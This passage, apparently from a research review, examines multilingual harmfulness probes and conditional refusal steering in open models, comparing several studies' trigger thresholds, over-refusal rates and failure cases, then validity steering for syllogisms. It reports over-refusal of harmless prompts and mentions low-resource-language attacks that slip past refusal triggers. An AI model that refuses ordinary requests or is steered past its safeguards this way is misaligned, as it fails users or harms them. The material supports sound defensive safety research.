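Higher fertility correlated with larger drops in AUROC (0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya). When Balani and Panda controlled for both chrF and fertility, the partial correlation between resource group and AUROC drop fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, neither significant. The effect of fertility was also not significant when they controlled for chrF and resource group. Nine languages are too few to separate causes that are so closely related.

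Balani and Panda cite Hindi as evidence that fertility does not fully explain the drop in AUROC. On Qwen, Hindi and Amharic have similar fertility (5.34 and 5.16), but AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. On Aya, however, Hindi's fertility is less than half of Amharic's (3.93 and 8.06), so the fertility explanation would predict its smaller drop there.

### Layers, tokens and prompts

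The easy and hard tests use different layers as well as different harmless prompts, because Balani and Panda chose the layer with the highest English AUROC for each test. On Qwen, which has 28 layers, they used layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard test. On Aya, which has 32, they used layers 3 and 20.

Models seem to share more across languages in their middle layers than in their last ones, so the hard probe might transfer badly partly because it works so near the end of the network. Aya offers some evidence against this, since its hard probe works at a relatively earlier layer than Qwen's and loses about as much in transfer. The paper gives no transfer results for both tests at the same layer, but Balani and Panda already have activations from every layer, so the comparison would be easy to make.

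The choice of token creates a problem like the one in Aziz and colleagues' study. Balani and Panda say that their probe targets harmfulness, but they use the last token of the prompt after adding the chat template, where refusal is the stronger signal. Harm and refusal usually go together in English, so a probe trained on English can rely on either. But Qwen rarely refuses either kind of request in Amharic, so a probe that relies on refusal would fail there even if Qwen recognised every harmful request. Repeating the hard test at the last token of the user's request would help settle this.

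The paper also misdescribes XSTest, calling the 200 harmful prompts in the hard test "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones. In XSTest, those 200 prompts are unsafe and the other 250 are safe. The benchmark's code repository, also called *XSTest*, identifies the unsafe prompts by a type that starts with "contrast". Balani and Panda's group sizes match this division, so they probably labelled the prompts correctly and only described them wrongly. If both groups had been safe, the probes' near-perfect English scores would have had nothing to do with harm.

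The hard test replaces the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, with XSTest's harmful prompts taking the place of AdvBench's. Some of the drop could come from the new harmful prompts being shorter, milder or harder to translate. Scoring AdvBench's harmful prompts against XSTest's harmless ones would show how much.

The results outside English are probably inflated, because the probes train on all 450 English prompts in each test and every test prompt in the other languages is a translation of one of them. If the model represents a Spanish prompt much like its English original, the probe may classify it correctly because it was trained on the original's label. New prompts could be harder to classify, especially in the languages that the model handles well. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring prompts that they had not used to compute the direction.

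The low AUROC in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic is hard to dismiss, because it appears in two models even though the overlap between training and test prompts should have raised it. The harmless prompts are only one of several possible causes of the drop. Gemma has not been given the hard test, and its representations might separate harmful from harmless prompts better, since it refuses far more selectively than Qwen in the low-resource languages Aziz and colleagues studied.

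### How far the two results conflict

The two studies both tested Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic and found that harmful prompts usually score higher than everyday ones, but they disagree about what this implies. Balani and Panda argue that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in low-resource languages, and that this test is too easy to reveal the deterioration.

Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. A probe trained in English can fail in Amharic because the model doesn't represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests there, or because it represents the difference along another direction. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by training a probe on hard Amharic prompts and testing it on other hard Amharic prompts. If that probe succeeded, it would show that the model represents the difference in Amharic, but along a direction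 the English probe misses.

An English trigger fails whether the model represents harm in the other language along a different direction or lacks the information, but the remedy differs. A different direction can be learned from labelled examples in that language, whereas missing information requires further training of the model.

Aziz and colleagues don't discuss the XSTest results in their paper. Its title describes the failures as "not representation failures", but in the text they argue only that many failures can't be explained by a complete absence of information about harm, and they accept that some languages may need better representations. An AUROC of 0.79 on hard prompts is compatible with this narrower claim. Balani and Panda accept that resetting a threshold can improve refusals even when the signal is weak.

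One proposed test is to add the English harmfulness direction to the activations and see whether this restores the separation between hard prompts. This cannot work at the layer where the direction is added, because it raises every prompt's score by the same amount and leaves the overlap unchanged. It could only help indirectly, through its effects on later layers.

### English directions in four African languages

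*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a more extreme failure. Oppong and colleagues studied Twi, a language of Ghana, together with Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they computed the average activation of harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, using the final token at layer 16. They then measured how much of the English difference, r, reappears in the other language's difference, d:

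retained component = 100 × (d · r) / (r · r)

If r = (3, 4) and d = (1.5, 2), the retained component is 50%. If d = (4, −3), which is at a right angle to r, the retained component is zero.

These are the results for literal translations of the harmful prompts, in percent:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
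| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili on Llama keeps more than a tenth of the English difference. Culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the other studies. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. For Qwen in Swahili, the value is −1.1%, but Balani and Panda's English probe had an AUROC of 0.991 for the same model and language on easy prompts.

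The choice of harmless prompts probably explains much of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues translated their harmful prompts from one English dataset, but took the harmless prompts from different datasets depending on the language. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from parallel English and Twi sentences, and the others from versions of the Aya dataset. The difference d therefore includes any differences in subject and style between those datasets.

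The effect could be large. Suppose harm moves the average activation by (3, 4) in both languages, but changing the harmless dataset adds (−4, −3) to the second difference. Then d = (−1, 1), and the retained component is only 4%, even though the two languages represent harm identically. Translating the same harmless prompts into every language, as Aziz and colleagues did, would largely avoid this problem.

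Results from the English probes that Oppong and colleagues trained are also less uniform. On Mistral, the probe assigned fairly high probabilities of harm to Swahili prompts, although the retained component was negative. The probe may have detected features associated with harm that the difference of averages did not capture.

Their interpretation is closer to Aziz and colleagues' than one would expect from the figures. They argue that models understand many harmful requests in these languages but do not connect them to the mechanism for refusing. In one of their examples, Mistral was asked in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods, and it agreed in Swahili. The main text says the model clearly understood the request, but a note beside the printed answer describes its understanding as limited. One such answer can't show whether the model recognised the harm.

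Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with one of several standard refusals. The average was 1.05% for the literal prompts. For Swahili it was 0.22%. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals to 22.9% of harmful Swahili prompts on Qwen and 38.6% on Llama. The two studies used different prompts, but the list of standard refusals probably misses many of the ways models refuse.

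### Training a probe on ten languages

If an English probe misses harm in other languages, an obvious remedy is to train it on more languages. *Latent Safety Probes* (April 2026) reports trying this with probes for four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The training set had 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Georgian. The test used 1,000 code-switched prompts per model, each mixing English with another language.

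Training the probes on ten languages instead of only English did not help, as average AUROC went from 0.503 to 0.497. Of the 40 combinations of model and language, 19 improved and 21 got worse. Mistral's probe gained 0.033 overall, but it lost 0.034 in a second run with a larger training set, so the gain was probably noise. The same retraining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised AUROC only from 0.489 to 0.494.

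However, the English-only probes also scored close to chance, between 0.474 and 0.576, on the prompts labelled as English, although probes in the same study detected ordinary harmful requests in English almost perfectly. The problem is therefore probably in the test prompts, the labels (which came from Llama Guard 3) or the kind of probe, and training on more languages would not fix any of these. A better test of multilingual training would use hard prompts on which the English probe succeeds in English but fails in the other language. Balani and Panda's probes show this pattern with Amharic.

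## Resetting the trigger for a new language

If a change of language only lowers a trigger's scores, a few labelled prompts in that language should be enough to find a new threshold. To test this, Aziz and colleagues built a trigger from high-resource languages, reset it for each of six low-resource languages, and used it to steer three models. This is the fullest direct test of conditional safety steering across languages, because they counted refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in every language.

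### Ten directions and one threshold

The training data is 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of ten high-resource languages, 4,000 in all. The method uses these prompts to compute a separate harmfulness direction for each language, then scales each direction to length 1.

A singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, then turns the ten directions into ten axes at right angles to each other. Because there are only ten directions to begin with, ten axes leave nothing out. A prompt's projections onto the axes give it ten coordinates, z, and logistic regression combines them into a score:

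g = w · z + c

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so g is too, and the trigger still relies on a single direction. But the regression fits only ten weights instead of several thousand, so it is less likely to learn accidental features of the training prompts.

The trigger fires when g is above a threshold τ. If there are no examples from the target language, τ comes from the high-resource prompts. If there are, Aziz and colleagues add b harmful and b harmless prompts in the target language, refit the regression, and choose the τ with the highest F1 score on those 2b prompts. This is the procedure in their text, but their pseudocode selects τ on all the training prompts together. With b = 32, the target language would then supply only 64 of 4,064 prompts and could hardly change τ. The text is probably correct, because the examples had a large effect on Llama, as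 described below.

One harmful and one harmless prompt can be enough to reset the threshold. If the harmful prompt scores 3 and the harmless one −2, any threshold between those scores gives an F1 of 1 on the pair. But if the harmless prompt scores higher, the best F1 is 0.67. Getting it requires a threshold below both scores, and the trigger will then fire on most prompts. The chance of drawing such a pair is 1 minus the AUROC, or 15% when the AUROC is 0.85.

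One or two examples per class often moved a badly placed threshold into a useful range, especially on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Directions computed from the target-language examples alone usually did worse than the high-resource directions when examples were few. Random directions with thresholds set on the same examples also did worse at every example budget above zero, so the benefit comes partly from the high-resource directions and not only from the new threshold.

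Averaged over budgets of 0 to 64 examples per class, the trigger's F1 in the low-resource languages was 0.895 on Gemma-2-9B, 0.815 on Qwen and 0.720 on Llama. With one axis instead of ten, the scores were 0.866, 0.781 and 0.680. Each language's test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so a trigger that fired on every prompt would have an F1 of 1,144/1,644, or 0.70. Llama's ten-axis average is barely better than that, although it includes the budgets at which the trigger's threshold was worst.

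### Adding the direction or removing it

The intervention uses v, a single harmfulness direction of length 1 computed from all ten languages together. If the trigger fires, the method adds λv at one middle layer. If not, it removes the component along v:

- h′ = h + λv if g > τ
- h′ = h − (h · v)v otherwise

The strength λ is calculated from the scores h · v of the training prompts in high-resource languages. It is the upper quartile of the harmful prompts' scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless prompts' scores. If these quartiles are 10 and 1, λ is 9. A harmful request in Khmer with a score of 3 then moves to 12 if the trigger fires.

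This rule saves the developer from tuning a strength for each language, but it sets λ larger than needed to offset a lower score. Any prompt that starts above the harmless lower quartile ends up above the harmful upper quartile.

The second branch is a bigger departure from CAST, which does not steer the model when its trigger does not fire. This method steers the model on every prompt. Removing v should help with harmless requests that the model would otherwise refuse. But if the trigger does not fire on the Khmer request, the request's score falls from 3 to 0, and the model becomes less likely to refuse it than it was without steering.

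### Results in six languages

The table gives refusal selectivity in percentage points. Each cell gives the score for the unsteered model, then for the method with high-resource data only, then for the method with 32 target-language examples per class.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13.9 / 46.0 / 46.2 | 85.2 / 91.7 / 93.1 | 37.8 / 28.0 / 52.3 |
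| Amharic | −1.0 / 17.1 / 21.8 | 58.3 / 71.7 / 75.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 23.9 |
| Burmese | 21.1 / 38.2 / 40.2 | 51.1 / 77.2 / 79.3 | 32.2 / 25.8 / 39.5 |
| Khmer | 24.1 / 47.0 / 58.7 | 68.9 / 79.8 / 82.7 | 39.6 / 21.7 / 53.4 |
| Sinhala | 29.8 / 44.4 / 49.1 | 61.2 / 76.6 / 82.2 | 36.1 / 26.7 / 56.2 |
| Yoruba | 3.7 / 39.2 / 38.6 | 36.2 / 56.6 / 64.8 | 11.0 / 9.1 / 23.5 |
| Average | 15.3 / 38.6 / 42.4 | 60.1 / 75.6 / 79.6 | 26.6 / 19.0 / 41.5 |

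The high-resource threshold was already usable on Qwen and Gemma. Without any target-language data, selectivity rose by 23 points on Qwen and 15 on Gemma. The 64 target-language examples added only about 4 more points on each.

The method made Llama worse when it used no target-language data. Refusals of harmful prompts fell in all six languages, from 32.5% to 24.3% on average, while over-refusal fell only from 5.9% to 5.2%. The drop probably comes from the intervention's second branch, which removes Llama's existing tendency to refuse when the trigger doesn't fire. If the high-resource threshold is too high for these languages, this happens on many harmful prompts. With 32 target-language examples per class, refusals of harmful prompts rose to 48.0% and over-refusal was 6.5%.

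Even with the examples, Qwen and Llama still refuse only about a third of harmful requests in Amharic. In Yoruba, Qwen refuses 87.2% of harmful prompts, but it also refuses 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8% without steering.

In the abstract, Aziz and colleagues cite "as few as 1 to 4" target-language examples per class, but that range applies to the trigger's F1 score. They report refusal rates after steering only for 0 and 32 examples per class, so it is unclear how much of Llama's improvement at 32 examples would appear with one or two.

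### CAST and AdaSteer against no steering

Aziz and colleagues compare their method with CAST and AdaSteer, each in two versions. One uses the original training data, and the other uses the same data as their own method, including the 32 examples per class. These are the averages over the six languages and three models, in percent:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
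| No steering | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| New gate, high-resource data only | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| New gate, 32 examples per class | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| CAST, adapted | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, adapted | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

The paper's headline comparison is between 54.5 for the new gate and 33.6 for adapted CAST, the strongest baseline. It does not set these beside the unsteered models, whose average follows from the three in the previous table:

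(15.3 + 60.1 + 26.6) / 3 = 34.0

Adapted CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts by 8.0 points and refusals of harmless ones by 8.4, so it brought no average gain. The other three baselines did worse than no steering. The new gate's advantage is best measured against no steering, which it beat by 20.5 points, close to its lead over CAST. Without Yoruba, where the refusals were odd, the gain is still 19.5 points.

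Some results differed from the averages, depending on the model. CAST helped slightly on Gemma, where both versions reached about 63, compared with 60.1 without steering. Its worst result was on Llama with the original data, where it made the model refuse 60% of harmless prompts. AdaSteer with its original data reached 28.1 on Llama, a little above the unsteered model and well above the new gate without target-language examples.

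AdaSteer had looked much better in its original tests by Zhao and colleagues, which included one attack that uses low-resource languages. AdaSteer blocked 100%, 90% and 86% of these attacks on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 67%, 14% and 1% for the unsteered models and 46%, 9% and 4% for CAST. But Zhao and colleagues measured over-refusal on two English test sets, XSTest and OKTest. With the same original data, Aziz and colleagues found that AdaSteer made Qwen refuse 59.6% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, and 81.6% of those in Amharic. Much of AdaSteer's apparent success on Qwen could therefore come from refusing prompts in unfamiliar languages, whether or not they are harmful.

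### Were the baselines adapted fairly?

The paper's appendix describes the adaptation briefly, and there are reasons to think that both baselines could have done better.

Aziz and colleagues computed CAST's condition vector and behaviour vector from the same harmful and harmless prompts. This loses the separation between harm and refusal that Lee and colleagues got by computing the behaviour vector from the openings of answers. The user has to tune the layers and strength of CAST's steering by hand, but the appendix by Aziz and colleagues gives neither. *C-ΔΘ* lists both for its CAST baseline.

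The results on Qwen suggest that these settings were poor. On average across languages, adapted CAST refused 28.9% of harmful and 13.6% of harmless prompts, almost the same as the unsteered model's 28.8% and 13.5%. Refusal rates in individual languages moved a few points in either direction. Either the trigger rarely fired on the right prompts or the steering was too weak to have much effect.

CAST had the advantage of an additional set of validation prompts for choosing its layer and threshold, while the new gate used only training prompts. This would help little if the validation prompts came mostly from high-resource languages, because CAST's threshold would then suit those languages. The new gate's main feature is a separate threshold for each language, which could also have been added to CAST.

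Fitting AdaSteer's compliance term requires harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Zhao and colleagues took these from OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts and then tuned the strengths by grid search. The adapted version used everyday Alpaca instructions instead. At the refusal rates measured in the high-resource languages, a model would refuse only about 12 to 34 of the 2,000 harmless training prompts. With so few examples, the compliance term could easily be too weak to cancel the refusal term, which fits the results on Llama, where adapted AdaSteer refused 88.8% of its harmful prompts and 87.5% of its harmless ones.

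The new method also differs from CAST in both its trigger and its intervention. Running CAST's intervention with the new trigger would show how much the reset threshold contributes by itself. Until someone does this, the comparison with unsteered models is safer to rely on, but it uses easy harmless prompts, and over-refusal would probably be higher on hard ones.

### Prompts that the models still answer

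A harmful prompt can get through because the trigger misses it or because the model answers despite steering. Aziz and colleagues counted both cases for the version with 32 examples per class. On Gemma, the trigger had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse. On Qwen, it had missed only 32.2%, and the method had steered the other 67.8% without producing a refusal. On Llama, the two cases were almost equally common, with 50.3% of the unrefused prompts steered.

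Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates gives the size of each problem, as a percentage of all harmful prompts:

| Model | Not refused | Missed by the trigger | Steered but not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

On Gemma, a better trigger would fix nearly all of the missing refusals. On Qwen, many would remain even with a perfect trigger, because about a quarter of all harmful prompts set off the trigger correctly and still aren't refused. Some of these responses may not be harmful, since the automatic judge counts garbled text as a failure to refuse, and strong steering can garble text.

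Harmful prompts that remained unrefused tended to lie closer to the threshold than those that the method had turned into refusals. On Gemma, the average distance was 0.276 for the unrefused prompts and 0.551 for the refused ones. Harmless prompts that the models newly refused were also closer to the threshold than harmless ones they still answered. A harmful prompt that falls just short of the threshold goes unrefused because the method does not steer it. It is less obvious why prompts that narrowly pass the threshold should also go unrefused, since the method adds the same λv to every prompt that passes. A low score may mean that the model represents the harm weakly, so that a refusal would take a larger push than λv.

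Another possible reason is that the effect of the addition does not last. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Kompella and Mahajan added a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of 19 during a single pass. Judging by the activations at that layer, this made refusal words more likely, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone by the output.

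When Kompella and Mahajan repeated the addition at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with 4% of the harmless ones. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure was 50% to 78%. Adding a random direction of the same length produced a refusal rate of about 13%. In a separate comparison of layers, steering turned 93% of answers into refusals at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

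Aziz and colleagues write their intervention in terms of the activation at the prompt's final token. If the software changes only that token, an obvious test for Qwen and Llama is to keep adding the direction during the answer. They also chose the layer where removing the direction suppresses refusals most, but the best layer for producing refusals could be earlier. Unlike Qwen and Llama, Sarvam reasons at length before it answers, mostly in English, which gives repeated steering more tokens to act on.

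Kompella and Mahajan also found an intervention that needs no direction. The attention step in the last layer reduced refusal, and halving its output turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals. Only 1 of 35 harmless prompts was affected, and perplexity rose by 9%. A late attention step also reduced refusal in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but amplifying the part that promotes refusal there raised refusals to only 59% before the text became incoherent.

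### Borrowing examples from another language

Labelled examples may be hard to find in the language that needs them, so Aziz and colleagues also tried examples from a different low-resource language. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Examples from the same language | Examples from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

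On Gemma, the source of the examples hardly matters, so the six languages probably shift its scores by similar amounts. A developer could calibrate Gemma once with Khmer examples and reuse the threshold for Yoruba. Doing the same on Llama would be a mistake, because an F1 of 0.628 is lower than the 0.70 of a trigger that fires on every prompt. Llama is also the model that depends most on target-language examples.

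### Other sources of harmful prompts

The trigger also has to work on harmful requests unlike those used to calibrate it. In the tests on MultiJail and IndoSafety, one example per class was the most useful setting. On Qwen and Gemma, a single harmfulness direction with its threshold reset worked better than the ten-axis trigger (the previous section gives the best Gemma results). On Llama, the ten-axis trigger worked better, and its balanced accuracy rose from 65.3% to 76.5% on MultiJail and from 56.0% to 71.3% on IndoSafety, apparently because of the one example per class.

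For IndoSafety, Aziz and colleagues also report results after steering. The last column covers prompts about sensitivities specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism or religious and ethnic tensions. All figures are percentages of harmful prompts.

| Model | Missed by the trigger | Not refused after steering | Not refused, regional prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 27.9 | 39.4 |
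| Gemma-2-9B | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | 37.8 | 49.8 |

The triggers miss about one harmful prompt in twenty on all three models, yet Qwen fails to refuse more than a quarter of the harmful prompts and Llama more than a third. So at least 22% of the harmful prompts on Qwen and 32% on Llama were steered but still not refused. This matches the pattern in the six low-resource languages, and here the intervention is clearly weaker than the trigger on both models. The miss rates don't measure false alarms, and the table does not report them.

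The regional prompts are about 12 points harder for Qwen and Llama. Developers who calibrate with translated English prompts would have few examples of such requests.

### Side effects and computing time

To check whether the models had lost ability, Aziz and colleagues used Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test. It covers four of the six languages, leaving out Burmese and Khmer. Average accuracy changed by +0.4 points on Qwen, +0.6 on Gemma and 0.0 on Llama.

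This is less reassuring than it seems, because accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall. MMLU questions have four options, so chance is 25%. Without steering, Gemma scored 23.0% in Yoruba and 23.1% in Amharic, Qwen scored between 26.2% and 28.0%, and the highest score of any model was Llama's 34.5% in Swahili. Gemma's 28.9% in Swahili is also surprisingly low given how well it distinguishes harmful from harmless Swahili requests, so the test setup may understate the models' ability. Comparing ordinary answers before and after steering would be more informative, particularly because the method removes v from every prompt it classifies as harmless.

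The method adds very little delay. Projecting an activation onto ten axes takes only about 40,000 multiplications per prompt.

### OMNIGuard, a detector trained on many languages

A developer can train the trigger on many languages from the start instead of resetting it for each one. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMNIGUARD* with a detector they later published as *MULTIGUARD*.

The first step is to find the layer at which the model treats translations as most alike. For each layer, the universality score, or U-Score, is the average cosine similarity between the activations for English sentences and their translations, minus the average for English sentences and unrelated sentences in the other language. If translations have a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. The subtraction is needed because at some layers all sentences have similar activations,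 whatever they mean. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81.

The detector averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens at that layer and passes the average to a small neural network with two hidden layers. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half benign, into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as base64. They trained the detector on about half of these languages and kept the rest for testing.

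On four tests of toxic text, accuracy averaged 73.4% at layer 57, which was chosen by U-Score, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. CAST and Aziz et al. choose layers by how well they separate prompts or affect refusals in the source languages, which does not directly measure whether a layer processes other languages similarly.

OMNIGuard's accuracy was 88.25% in high-resource natural languages and 85.56% in low-resource ones, a gap of under 3 points. PolyGuard, a separate language model trained to detect harmful text in 17 languages, had a gap of about 15 points, scoring 94.47% and 79.22%. Of the six low-resource languages in the steering tests, Swahili was included in OMNIGuard's training, while Amharic and Sinhala were held out for testing. OMNIGuard also tended to be more accurate in languages in which Llama could recognise the sentiment of a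 sentence, so the detector still depends on how well the underlying model handles a language.

OMNIGuard's overall accuracies probably overstate how well it separates harmful prompts from benign ones. Several of the benchmarks, including MultiJail, contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Two others, Jigsaw and ToxicText, must be about half benign, because one baseline detector that almost never flags anything scores about 50% on them and close to 0% on the harmful-only benchmarks. OMNIGuard scored 76.7% on Jigsaw and 75.1% on ToxicText.

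Aziz and colleagues compared their trigger with a version of OMNIGuard and found that theirs did as well or better, especially on Qwen. But they trained OMNIGuard on the same ten high-resource languages as their own trigger and then fine-tuned it on the few target-language examples. This compares the two designs fairly on equal data, but it doesn't test the original idea, which relied on 37 languages and ciphers and a 70-billion-parameter model. OMNIGuard's network also has millions of weights, which puts it at a disadvantage when it has only a few examples to learn from.

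Training on many languages could let a developer avoid collecting examples for each new one, but it requires translating a training set into dozens of languages. OMNIGuard only detects harmful prompts, so it could replace the trigger in a steering method but not the intervention.

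## Conditional steering of reasoning and style across languages

In the refusal experiments, steering directions from high-resource languages worked at least partly in other languages, but triggers and thresholds often had to be reset. Work on other behaviours helps show whether this pattern is specific to safety. One study uses a probe trained on English to steer judgements about logical arguments in ten languages. Another trains gates that control a model's output language and style at the same time.

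### Valid arguments and plausible conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the premises are false. "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. "All cats are animals; some animals are pets; so some cats are pets" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. People tend to reject the argument about whales and accept the one about cats. Language models make the same mistakes, which are known as the content effect.

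*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-32B. The model correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones. Letting the model reason step by step before answering cut the average gap from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points.

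They also computed one direction for validity and another for plausibility. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 to 0.64, so moving an activation towards "plausible" also moves it partly towards "valid".

### A probe that picks the target

In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the content effect in English and nine other languages. They built syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion) from 24 logical schemes and had GPT-4 translate them. They count German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese as high-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource.

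A linear probe trained only on English activations labels each argument as valid or invalid. The intervention then moves the activation h towards C, the average activation of English arguments in that class:

h′ = h + α(C − h)

The average includes only arguments that the unsteered model had judged correctly. Like K-CAST, the method steers every input, and the probe determines only where to steer it.

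According to the appendix, α is 1, which reduces the formula to h′ = C. Suppose the average for valid arguments is (4, 5), and the probe labels two arguments with activations (2, 1) and (3, 6) as valid. Both activations become (4, 5), so the steered activation contains no information about the argument except the probe's label. The appendix implies that the software replaces only the last token's activation, in which case later layers can still get information about the argument from earlier tokens.

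Maraia and colleagues also tried more complex targets, but the class average was usually the most accurate. Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, it raised mean accuracy across the nine other languages from 65.27% to 83.43% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 67.35% to 82.30% on Gemma-2-9B, from 60.12% to 71.62% on Mistral-7B and from 57.62% to 77.00% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Smaller gains in low-resource languages

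The appendix gives results for each language. The table shows accuracy in percent, unsteered / steered, with the six high-resource languages averaged.

| Model | English | High-resource | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 / 97.3 | 64.9 / 88.7 | 63.9 / 78.0 | 62.9 / 67.8 | 71.2 / 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 / 89.6 | 68.6 / 88.1 | 66.5 / 72.7 | 63.9 / 67.0 | 64.3 / 72.7 |
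| Mistral-7B | 64.0 / 92.5 | 60.5 / 79.1 | 61.5 / 57.2 | 56.2 / 63.1 | 58.6 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 / 87.4 | 57.5 / 84.5 | 58.5 / 69.9 | 52.5 / 65.6 | 63.3 / 73.6 |

The method gains 19 to 27 points in the high-resource languages, about as much as in English. The gains are much smaller in the low-resource languages, and Mistral gets worse in Bengali and Telugu. This pattern resembles the results for harmfulness triggers, although the task is unrelated to safety. Some figures may contain copying errors. For example, Gemma's steered results for Bengali and Telugu are identical to two decimal places.

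Maraia and colleagues also found that rewording the arguments in English, for example from "All celestial bodies are stars" to "Every single celestial body is a star", lowered steered accuracy. On Qwen, it fell from 97.3% to 88.7%, the same as the model's average in the high-resource languages. On Gemma and Llama, rewording lowered accuracy more than translation into those languages did. Translation lowered it clearly more than rewording only on Mistral. Part of the loss outside English may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than the language itself.

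### Does the answer repeat the probe?

Maraia and colleagues measure the steering separately from the probe by defining steering efficiency as the accuracy on only the arguments that the probe labelled correctly. Mistral's steering efficiency is 100% in English and averages 96.9% in the other languages. They conclude that Mistral represents logical validity consistently across languages, and that the English probe is the weak part.

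As with K-CAST, a simpler explanation is that steering just makes the model repeat the probe's label, which is also the correct answer to the question. Efficiency would then be near 100% even if the model did no reasoning.

If the steered model always repeats the probe's prediction, its accuracy should equal the probe's, but if it also reasons for itself, it should sometimes correct the probe and score higher. The published figures allow a rough check.

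| Model | English, probe | English, steered model | Other languages, probe | Other languages, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.34 | 97.30 | 87.08 | 83.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.37 | 89.63 | 91.67 | 82.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.20 | 92.45 | 80.62 | 71.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.69 | 87.41 | 82.66 | 77.00 |

The steered model never beats the probe. In English, Qwen and Mistral match it almost exactly.

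The figures in the other rows have a problem. For Llama outside English, steering efficiency is 100%, meaning the model answered correctly whenever the probe was right. Its accuracy should be at least the probe's 82.66%, but the paper reports 77.00%, and averaging its results for individual languages gives 79.6%. For all four models, steered accuracy is lower than the probe's accuracy multiplied by the efficiency. One possible reason is that the paper's accuracy gives equal weight to four categories of argument, which matters if the categories differ in size. Either way, the figures give no evidence that the models corrected the probe's mistakes.

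Other results also suggest that steering can set the answer directly. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity vector when Qwen2.5-32B had judged an argument invalid and subtracted it when the model had judged one valid. Doing this at late layers reversed nearly every verdict, whether or not the original was correct.

One of the more complex targets Maraia and colleagues tried is a prediction of the model's activation for the same argument with letters in place of words, such as "all X are Y". On Llama, steering towards this target had an efficiency of only 47% in English, even though the probe was right on every argument counted. The unsteered model judges such abstract arguments poorly, so their activations are a poor guide to the right answer. The class averages come only from correctly judged arguments, so they contain the right verdict by design. But steering towards a class average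 doesn't always determine the answer either. On EuroLLM-9B, it had an efficiency of 84% in English and 82% in other languages.

A classifier can also do this kind of task without steering a language model. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a small text classifier that correctly judged the validity of every argument in a multilingual test. If a probe already gives the right answer, software could output the probe's label instead of steering the model.

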